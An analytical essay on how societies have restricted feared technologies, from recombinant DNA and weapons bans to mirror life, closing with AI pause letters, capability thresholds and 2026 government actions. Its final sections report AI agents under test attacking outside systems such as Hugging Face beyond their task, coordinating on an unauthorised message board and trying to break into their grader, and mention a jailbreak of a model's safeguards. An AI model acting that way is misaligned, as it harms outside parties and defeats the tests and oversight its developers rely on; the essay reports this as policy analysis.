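Taking the first restriction anywhere in the world, the six cases divide as follows.

| Stage | Restriction came after it | Restriction came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy demonstration in the table above | Recombinant DNA, lasers, gain-of-function research, supersonic flight | Cloning, genome editing |
| Earliest relevant proxy | All six | None |
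| Full demonstration | Supersonic flight | The other five, three of them with no confirmed full demonstration so far |
| Routine use | None | All six |
| First harm | Supersonic flight, possibly lasers | The other four |

Societies therefore seem to act in time if their restrictions are compared with full demonstrations, but to wait if they are compared with proxies. The row for full demonstrations also depends on what people feared. If they feared any mixing of genes from distant species, the frog experiment of October 1973 counts as a full demonstration, and it came nine months before the scientists' letter. If they feared the making of any transmissible bird flu virus, the flu results of September 2011 count, and they came four months before the researchers' pause.

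The choice of country affects the comparison as much as the choice of stage. Heritable editing had been a crime in Germany for almost 28 years when He Jiankui made his announcement, but China made it a crime only 25 months afterwards. Because He Jiankui worked in China, the German date is a poor guide to how well the world had prepared.

Whichever dates we choose, the first restriction in all six cases came after someone had demonstrated the feared technology or something at least distantly related to it, and before the technology was in routine use. Even the German law of 1990 came after biologists had cloned frogs and added heritable genes to mice.

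The first half of this pattern is not very informative, because almost every invention has a precursor, and an analyst who looks back far enough will nearly always find a proxy demonstration that came before the restriction. The second half could have been false, but it may result from how people chose the cases.

### What the six cases leave out

People cite these six technologies because somebody restricted them, so the sample cannot show how often restriction happens. Measuring that would require a complete list of the technologies people seriously feared in this period, which nobody has. Six restrictions would be half of a list of twelve but only 1% of a list of six hundred.

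A list that includes failed attempts is a better sample. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) tabulate 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster bombs. They judge that six failed, three were short-lived, three collapsed after the Cold War, and 29 were at least partly successful. The results of the other three, all ancient, are unknown. But the table omits weapons that nobody tried to control, and Scharre and Lamberth say that states usually compete in military technology without any arms control.

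The Hague conference of 1899 is an especially useful case because the delegates chose what to ban without knowing how things would turn out. They banned three emerging weapons: shells that spread asphyxiating gas, explosives dropped from balloons, and bullets that expand inside the body. Only the ban on expanding bullets kept a weapon out of use in war. Britain was already making such bullets, so the one lasting ban applied to a weapon that already existed. The delegates understood the other two weapons less well. For example, they banned gas in shells but not in canisters, and Germany used canisters in the First World War.

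Outside the six cases, restriction has sometimes come after routine use. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million landmines in 68 countries, according to Scharre and Lamberth, and 122 states signed a treaty against anti-personnel mines in 1997. Industry had used chlorofluorocarbons for decades before governments restricted them. So although restriction came before routine use in the six cases, this is not a general rule.

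Matthijs Maas argued in Verfassungsblog that people make the opposite mistake and count too few cases of restraint. They easily remember new weapons and failed treaties, but a machine that nobody built gets little notice. Some abandoned projects left no public record. When people do learn that a state gave up a promising technology because of its risks, they often assume that the technology would never have worked and that the state knew this.

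Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says many need much more study. The cases include a Soviet plan for a national computer network and a ten-gigaton bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Governments also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

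Many of these cases do not show whether restriction comes early or late. Most states that gave up nuclear weapons programmes did so after the full demonstration in 1945. In other cases the reason for stopping is doubtful. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because drivers thought petrol cars more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time are a simpler explanation. The longer version of the essay, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, concludes that people should be "slightly more optimistic" about restraint.

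AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. This excludes technologies that were merely unprofitable. By October 2023 the group had investigated three cases, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists with rough estimates of what people gave up:

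- Climate engineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, but opposition has held back even the experiments needed to prepare for it.
- Some countries have given up nuclear power worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines could have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

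These estimates suggest that people sometimes forgo very large benefits, though each range spans a factor of ten. Some restrictions on nuclear power also came late. Italy voted on it in 1987 and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants, long after both countries had begun using it. The group also lists about a dozen possible cases that it had not investigated, including airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. But like the six cases, these are all technologies that somebody resisted. Estimating how often people resist tempting technologies would also require counting the ones they went ahead with.

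Selecting famous restrictions makes restraint look more common than it is. Overlooking technologies that were never built has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger.

### Bans on things that nobody had done

Governments have banned several activities that no one had yet carried out.

| Activity | Agreement | Sign that someone wanted to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Putting weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | The Soviet Union developed a missile that would travel part of an orbit |
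| Putting weapons or bases on the Moon | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Little |
| Putting nuclear weapons on the seabed | Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Little |
| Mining in Antarctica | Environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, 1991 | Governments had negotiated rules to permit it |

These bans appear to be clear cases of restriction before full demonstration. President Nixon wanted a seabed treaty that would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", according to Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*. But a ban on something nobody wants to do is easy to agree on and keep.

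Critics made this objection at the time. Time's *Armaments Hands Beneath the Sea* rated the proposed seabed treaty well below the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. In 1975, Firmage and Henry complained in *Vladivostok and Beyond* that there was "scant evidence that anyone intended deployment" of seabed weapons, while the superpowers remained largely free to build the weapons they did want.

The negotiations support the critics. In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed banning all military use of the seabed beyond twelve miles from the coast. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this would have included the American submarine-listening devices on the ocean floor. The United States refused and offered to ban only weapons of mass destruction, which is what the treaty does. The treaty therefore still allowed the one military use of the seabed that a superpower was known to value.

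Nuclear weapons in orbit would also have had serious disadvantages. An enemy can track a satellite and predict its path, whereas a submarine can hide and launch its missiles from close to the target. Bringing a warhead down accurately from orbit takes extra fuel. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that bans on extending warfare into places such as the Moon and Antarctica have lasted only where the weapons would have had little military value and the rule was very clear.

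The objection is weakest for Antarctic mining. Governments spent most of the 1980s negotiating a convention to regulate it and adopted the text in 1988, but Australia and France then refused to ratify it. In 1991 the same group of states agreed to prohibit mining. At least some of these governments had thought mining worth preparing for, although no company had opened a mine and working under the ice would have been extremely expensive.

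Contemporaries can also be wrong about what others want. Firmage and Henry included biological weapons among those "not even feasible for serious use", and thought the 1972 convention against them had achieved little. The Soviet Union had signed that convention but was secretly building a very large biological weapons programme. More recently, NATO's secretary general has warned that Russia may want to put nuclear weapons in space. Governments may give up little when they adopt a ban, but the ban may become more valuable later if someone starts to want what it prohibits.

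Even so, these four bans add little to the case for restraining a high-demand technology early. They show that governments can agree on a rule before any demonstration, which some people doubt, but not that the rule would survive if breaking it offered large profits or a military advantage.

### Delay and permanent restraint

Several restrictions in the six cases only delayed the work. The general deferral of recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months, the flu researchers' pause lasted twelve months, and the American funding pause of 2014 lasted 38 months. Others are still in force. The German ban on cloning has lasted almost 36 years, and the FAA's speed limit has lasted more than 53 years, although the agency is now replacing it.

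Some philosophers doubt that restrictions can do more than delay a technology. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". People often shorten this to the claim that whatever can be built eventually will be.

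Bostrom reasons that neglecting a line of research does not permanently prevent the capability it could have produced. Someone may reach the same capability by another route, or general progress in knowledge and instruments may make the original route easy enough that a tiny effort succeeds. CRISPR, for example, made heritable editing feasible for a small team almost 22 years after Germany outlawed it. On this view, the choices that funders and governments make today would affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does.

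The conjecture would be false if some physically possible capability were too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or if people could develop one but never did. Bostrom allows that someone might accept the general idea without thinking it strictly true.

The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular machines. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so even some fairly simple ones will never exist. He gives two examples of ideas that people eventually realised. Leonardo da Vinci designed a flying machine with an airscrew, and the helicopter followed centuries later. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and most of it had been built by 1991.

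These examples have the same weakness as the six restrictions, because people remember an old idea better once somebody has carried it out. The conjecture is also very hard to test. It sets no deadline, so even a ban that lasted five hundred years would not refute it.

Historians and economists disagree about how much the path of invention could have varied, and *Are Technologies Inevitable* presents arguments on both sides. Inventors can combine existing parts in a huge number of ways, and an early lead can attract most of the later investment, so a different start might have produced different technologies. But only a small share of the combinations may be useful, and people may be able to discover the same laws of nature by many routes. The second argument is more persuasive for basic scientific capabilities, such as editing DNA, than for particular products, such as a supersonic airliner.

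Restriction may still be useful even if the conjecture is true because, as Bostrom says, having a capability does not mean using it. Laboratories have been able to clone human embryos since 2013, but there has been no confirmed birth. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have not done so. Societies could therefore permanently refrain from using a technology even if the conjecture is true, although this becomes harder as the technology gets cheaper and more people can use it. Sandberg expects somebody to eventually develop any deadly technology that needs only small, cheap and easily hidden facilities, even if that is illegal.

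Delay can also be valuable in itself, because protective technologies may arrive first. Sandberg argues that if people had invented vaccines before they began making long ocean voyages, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

By Scharre and Lamberth's account, Japan's shoguns effectively prohibited firearm production for about 250 years, although Japanese armies had already used guns widely in battle. The Antarctic mining ban is much more recent and has no expiry date, but from 2048 any of the treaty's voting members may call a conference to review it.

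## Why restriction usually waits for a demonstration, and when it has not

Legislators hear about many more dangers than they have time to deal with. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a law is most likely to pass when people recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood is favourable, all at once. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. A disaster or a startling discovery can open one, and it usually closes soon.

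In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Because everyone learns of it at once, opponents of a new rule have little chance to keep the subject off the agenda. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

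Governments sometimes restrict a technology after an event that did not involve it. The laboratory accidents of 2014 led the United States to stop funding research that made viruses more transmissible, although the accidents were unrelated to such research. A hurried response can also produce a poor rule, as when Britain passed its emergency cloning Act to close a legal gap that did not exist. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, gives the example of Chernobyl, which was a good argument for designing reactors responsibly but which much of the public took as a reason to abolish nuclear power.

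Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident, and opponents of trials that deliberately infect volunteers cite the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. Korzekwa cannot tell how much these events changed people's minds and how much they just gave existing opponents a memorable example. Hindsight can also mislead, because people tend to notice a focusing event only if a law followed. The alarming mousepox result of 2001, for example, did not lead any government to halt similar research.

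### Threats that nobody has seen

At the Hague conference of 1899, the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan objected to a ban on gas shells. He argued that nobody could prove the shells were inhumane because nobody had developed them yet. The same objection applies to a ban on any weapon before its first use, and many governments were just as sceptical about blinding lasers in the 1980s.

Campaigners against a weapon can show people its victims. If it has none yet, they can try to provoke the same shock by comparing it with a weapon that people already condemn. The campaign against blinding lasers pointed to soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Its supporters also pointed out that no state still blinded people as a punishment, although many still executed them. The political scientist Richard Price calls this technique grafting, because it attaches a new objection to an established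 one. The technique needs a convincing comparison, and critics say the campaign against autonomous weapons exaggerates the danger.

Renic argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the best opportunity to control a weapon is probably the moment of "viability", when people expect a version fit for battle soon. Blinding lasers fit this well, because by 1995 they were for sale but no army depended on them. The advice is less useful if negotiators cannot tell when a technology is nearly ready, or if its first use could do irreversible harm.

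### Who expects to gain

Developers of a technology know early that they would lose money or influence under a restriction, so they have reason to fight it. The people the technology might harm often do not know that they are at risk. Once the harm is visible they can organise, as residents under military flight paths did after hearing sonic booms.

Opposition to a restriction is weaker when no particular company would collect most of the technology's benefits. Korzekwa considers unclear incentives the biggest reason to doubt that AI Impacts' three cases (climate engineering, nuclear power and trials that infect volunteers) show strong resistance to temptation. Much of the value would have gone to the public as cleaner air, a cooler climate or earlier vaccines. It is not clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by finishing a COVID-19 vaccine two months sooner.

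Korzekwa still found several things that helped to stop these technologies:

- Social norms were a strong deterrent, especially when regulators enforced them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the rules might have lost its standing among doctors as well as paying a fine.
- Regulators get the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but little credit if it goes well, so they have reason to refuse.
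- Scientists have particular influence over a field while it is small. Climate researchers largely avoided climate engineering until prominent colleagues broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.
- Limits on use also slowed development. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to reduce construction and the experience that came with it.

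An early restriction can last because of its effect on development. Some people oppose experiments in climate engineering because nobody has shown that the technology is safe, but nobody can show this without experiments. Of the four influences, scientists' opinions are probably the most useful before a demonstration, because regulators can refuse permission only if the technology already falls under their authority, and the public rarely has strong feelings about something it has not heard of.

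### Explosive bullets and bombs from balloons

In the 1860s, armies acquired bullets that exploded on impact. Their designers had meant them for ammunition wagons, but by 1867 a new version also exploded inside a human body. Russia offered to give up the bullets if other states did the same. In 1868, nineteen states agreed to the St Petersburg Declaration, which banned explosive bullets before armies had used them widely. Britain secured a clause that limited the ban to wars between the signatories. Nearly all of these were European, so Britain could still use the bullets in colonial wars.

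Thirty years later, at Dum Dum near Calcutta, Britain was making bullets that expanded instead of exploding. It wanted them because its new rifle made small wounds that often failed to stop an attacker. When other governments proposed a ban at The Hague in 1899, the official leading the discussion pointed out that the wording resembled what Britain had accepted in 1868. The conference adopted the ban, and Britain accepted it by 1907.

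This history supports the view that an early rule is worth having even if it is narrow or fails. Later negotiators can copy its wording and remind reluctant governments of what they have already accepted. But the other delegations at The Hague expected the ban to hurt mainly Britain, which might have been reason enough to vote for it.

The bombing of cities is a harder test of this view. In 1899 delegates agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. They limited it to five years because they expected more accurate airships soon. France, Germany and Italy ratified the ban while military aviation was primitive, then opposed its renewal in 1907 after each had made progress. Britain had refused to ratify it, but by 1907 wanted an extension because it feared that aircraft would threaten its navy. The 1907 conference instead prohibited the bombing of undefended towns.

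An Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911, and by the end of the First World War all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules against bombing civilians to terrorise them, but the major powers never adopted them. Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, attribute Hitler's restraint to fear of retaliation rather than to law. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Germany began the Blitz. Governments did not formally agree on detailed rules for air attacks on land until 1977, 78 years after they banned bombing from balloons.

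The earlier rules had some influence in the meantime. The League of Nations cited the 1923 draft when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China, and a Tokyo court relied on it in a 1963 case about the atomic bombs. But the rules protected few people during the wars they were written for, and the destruction of the Second World War would probably have persuaded governments to write new rules even without the old ones. The claim that early failures help is also hard to disprove, because almost any later rule can be said to derive from an earlier one. The argument is more convincing for bullets, because the delegates of 1899 reused the wording of 1868.

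### What makes a weapons ban succeed

Lamberth and Scharre argue that whether arms control succeeds depends on how much states want it and how practical it is. States weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and the risk of destabilising relations between states. Four other factors determine whether a ban is practical.

| Factor | Condition that favours a ban | Example |
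|---|---|---|
| Military value | The weapon adds little | States have largely given up chemical weapons but not nuclear ones |
| Perceived horribleness | People find the effects unacceptable | Bullets that leave glass shards, which X-rays cannot detect |
| Clarity | The ban has few or no exceptions | The ban on anti-personnel mines has done better than limits on submarine warfare |
| Ability to comply | Soldiers are unlikely to break it by accident | The stray German bombs of 1940 ended restraint |
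| Verification | Others can check compliance | Inspectors check for chemical weapons |
| Number of states | Only a few need to agree | American and Soviet missile treaties |

None of these factors requires a demonstration, although a demonstration can change several of them. Seeing a weapon in use may convince governments that it is horrible, but also that it is valuable. Campaigners who wait for a demonstration could therefore lose the support of states that would earlier have agreed to give up the weapon because they thought it useless, as happened with bombing between 1899 and 1907. Lamberth and Scharre also point out that a weapon may be easier to ban before armies depend on it for defence.

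They find that an agreement's legal status makes little difference to its success. States mostly comply because they fear that others will respond in kind. In a study of 48 wars between states, James Morrow found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. If so, an early treaty is mainly useful for clarifying what each side expects of the other.

### Why some pauses can start earlier than others

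Herzog and Parson divide moratoria into three types by purpose. The purpose affects how much evidence people need before they start a pause and what would persuade them to end it.

| Type | When it starts | Who starts it | When it can end | Clear examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | An activity may cause serious harm that people do not understand or control well | Researchers or a government | After people have assessed the risks and agreed on controls | Recombinant DNA, flu viruses |
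| Principled conflict | Opponents think the activity wrong but lack the support for a full ban | A government or other outside authority | After one side wins or the dispute fades | American fetal research |
| Bargaining | Negotiators fear that someone will do something tempting that ruins the talks | The parties to the talks | After they reach agreement, though it may last indefinitely | Nuclear tests, Antarctic territorial claims |

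A demonstration matters most for risk-management pauses, because it gives people reason to think the danger is real. Such a pause should stop the risky work but allow the studies needed to measure the risk. Biologists could improve containment for recombinant DNA without doing the most dangerous experiments. It is harder to separate research from the risky work in climate engineering, because a field trial differs from full deployment mainly in scale. Herzog and Parson therefore suggest an initial pause of perhaps ten years, with terms that governments can revise as they learn more.

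A moral objection does not depend on a demonstration. People who think it is wrong to clone a person can object long before cloning is possible, which may help explain why Germany legislated against it in 1990. They are also unlikely to change their minds if cloning becomes safer. Herzog and Parson expect a sharper dispute over cloning if the risk to the child, which President Clinton's commission relied on, ever falls.

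Bargaining pauses can also come early, since the parties only need to agree that acting alone would spoil the negotiations. Some last much longer than the talks. In 2016 every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was still observing a moratorium on tests, even though no comprehensive treaty had come into force.

### Mirror life

Biologists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life almost exclusively uses left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars, including the sugar in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), such a bacterium could not evolve from existing life because too many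 molecules would have to change at once, but scientists might one day build one in a laboratory.

Immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and so might the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria. Most antibiotics would not work on it either. It might have trouble digesting ordinary food, but some natural bacteria can live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, and their mirror versions could do the same. If it escaped, it might cause deadly infections in people, animals and crops, and spread like an invasive species.

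Some scientists think these fears are exaggerated. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus, in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), that short chains of mirror amino acids had provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work, and thinks mirror versions of others would be fairly easy to make. The WHO accepts that new treatments should be possible, but doubts that anyone could protect all the affected species.

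Scientists warned about mirror life as early as 1992, but *Biological risk from the mirror world* reports that most of those who considered it expected it to be harmless. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries called for an end to research aimed at creating it. Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create a mirror organism, even one with built-in containment, without compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Zimmer (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that a 299-page technical report supported the warning.

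Katarzyna Adamala had herself worked towards making mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that other signatories had also given up such work. The signatories did not ask colleagues to stop making mirror molecules for medicines or trying to build ordinary cells from scratch.

*Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* lists four expert meetings in 2025. The British government held one in January, Washington-based Carnegie held a workshop in May, and others followed in Paris in June and Manchester in September. Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the scientists' recommendations that September. According to the record of the British meeting, people will not understand many of the risks unless mirror life is created. This makes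 it difficult to say what evidence could end the restraint. But researchers can test immune responses to mirror molecules without making a bacterium, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such studies.

In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called on governments to define red lines well before mirror life became feasible, and suggested a global forum to do so. The U.S. Government's July 2026 funding ban, which covers mirror organisms, came 19 months after the December 2024 warning. Some of its signatories had already written in *Think Global Health* that scientists' self-restraint would not be enough.

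So far, the scientists have not given up much. According to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, the main benefit of mirror bacteria would be to produce mirror drugs, which the body breaks down more slowly than ordinary ones. But WHO thinks improved chemical methods could supply enough of these drugs without the bacteria. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, but *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes the field as small and not heavily funded. Success was also distant. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to thirty years.

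Mirror life is good evidence that scientists can hold back because of an argument, without an accident or a finished organism, but much weaker evidence that they would give up something lucrative or nearly complete. Scientists also had proxy demonstrations, since chemists had already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material.

The incentives are stronger for some intermediate steps. A cell needs ribosomes to assemble its proteins, and each ribosome consists of more than fifty proteins and several strands of RNA. Nobody has made a synthetic ribosome, mirror or ordinary, that works well enough for a cell. Some researchers want a mirror ribosome because it could make mirror molecules easier to manufacture, while others think it should not be built. In a presentation to the National Academies, supporters of the 2024 warning opposed any research intended to establish the key enabling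 technologies.

Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has proposed starting with a global moratorium on work explicitly meant to bring mirror cells closer, and leaving the harder cases to later conferences. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, wants the limit on research set well short of a mirror bacterium, so that a small breach would not be catastrophic. Scientists had not agreed on where to set the limit by July 2026, and Oehm told BBC Science Focus that research was already eroding some of the possible limits.

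## What AI milestones have led to so far

Unlike mirror bacteria, advanced AI is already on sale, and the companies that make it compete fiercely. People also fear several different dangers from it, including models that help criminals attack computer systems and models that act against their developers' wishes. Most milestones so far have been proxy demonstrations of such dangers in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

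A restriction on AI can limit training, in which a developer uses data, practice tasks and enormous computing power to give a model its abilities, or release, in which customers get access to the model. If only release is restricted, the developer can still use the model internally and train a stronger one.

### Appeals in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium.

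The scientists who signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA could have done the experiments themselves, and they gave some of them up. Few signers of the 2023 letter, which called for a pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4, controlled a laboratory that could train one. Elon Musk soon did, because he founded a competitor to OpenAI that year.

In October 2025 the institute published a shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The statement did not say who would decide whether these conditions had been met. No particular milestone prompted it, and it did not limit training or release either.

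### Capability thresholds

AI companies had meanwhile begun to write conditional restrictions for themselves. A company first decides which abilities would be dangerous, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks without human help. It then designs tests for those abilities and runs the tests on each new model. If a model's measured ability reaches a set level, called a capability threshold, the company may not continue until it has the safeguards its policy requires.

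Such a rule ties the restriction to a demonstration in a test, which is meant to come before any harm. A similar rule for cloning would have specified, before 1997, what laboratories had to stop doing once someone cloned a sheep. In principle, this reduces the lag between demonstration and restriction to almost nothing, because nobody has to negotiate a response after the result.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 as the first of its kind. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, also dates from 2023. A model that reaches the framework's highest level, "Critical", needs safeguards during development as well as before release, so the framework can limit training. By the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, more than sixteen companies had committed to safety plans.

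The weakness is that the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and can rewrite the policy. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the revised policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

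That is a reasonable worry, and it applied just as much in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment to pause is useful mainly when it is hard to keep, and by 2026 this one was. To avoid this problem, Alaga and Schuett had proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that if one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers would pause related work too. The companies have not adopted such a scheme.

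### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. President Trump prepared an executive order in response but postponed it, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He signed a slimmer version on 2 June.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Officials also had sixty days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days before other trusted partners received it. The order's terms did not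 limit the training or release of models, and it states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance of new ones.

### Two models withdrawn

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version for ordinary customers, with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company withdrew both models from everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

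According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without public consultation, and had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal basis plausible but thought it far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

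The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the order. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards). He said the jailbreak could turn Fable into a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that recalling models for such narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

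Outsiders could not easily judge these accounts because the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Two facts make it doubtful that the model's capability was the only reason for the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability, and it was already in a bitter legal fight with Anthropic. According to the R Street Institute, Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models because it would not loosen contract terms against their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that the order followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers already had the models.

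On 26 June the government allowed a restricted release of Mythos 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The restriction had lasted less than three weeks and applied to access, not training, but because it covered foreign employees, it probably also hindered some of Anthropic's research.

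It may have had a longer effect on other companies. On the day of the partial release, OpenAI introduced its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners instead of the public. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported that Washington had requested this. OpenAI had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The administration approved a general release about twelve days later.

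*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice because companies now know what may happen if they refuse a request. The center is left-leaning and often criticizes Trump, but the free-market R Street Institute reached much the same conclusion about the June order. The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare, reports that in October it was still unclear even which models the framework covered.

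### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside computer systems without being told to. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. The best-known target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

OpenAI and METR, an independent institute that tests AI models, published reports on the incident in late August. METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, rather than the one or two that people had first thought were responsible (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, trying to work out how to pass a common test of hacking skill.

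The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more worried by how the agents behaved. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

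This makes the incident a warning shot, an AI incident that does limited damage but shows that a similar, more capable system could do far more. People who feared only that agents would attack real systems on their own initiative could call it a full demonstration, while for those who feared a catastrophe it was a proxy. The forecast of what a stronger swarm could do is Amodei's judgement, not a finding of METR's investigation. Amodei, who runs a competitor of OpenAI, did not treat the incident as OpenAI's failure alone and acknowledged that similar, less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic.

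### OpenAI slows its own training

In response, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let individual projects resume as it secured them. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, has produced much of the recent progress in AI.

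A second milestone came from a test of Astra, a forthcoming OpenAI model that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. The Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, and to do more testing before any release. OpenAI acted on only preliminary evidence, which is a stricter standard than waiting for proof that the model was dangerous.

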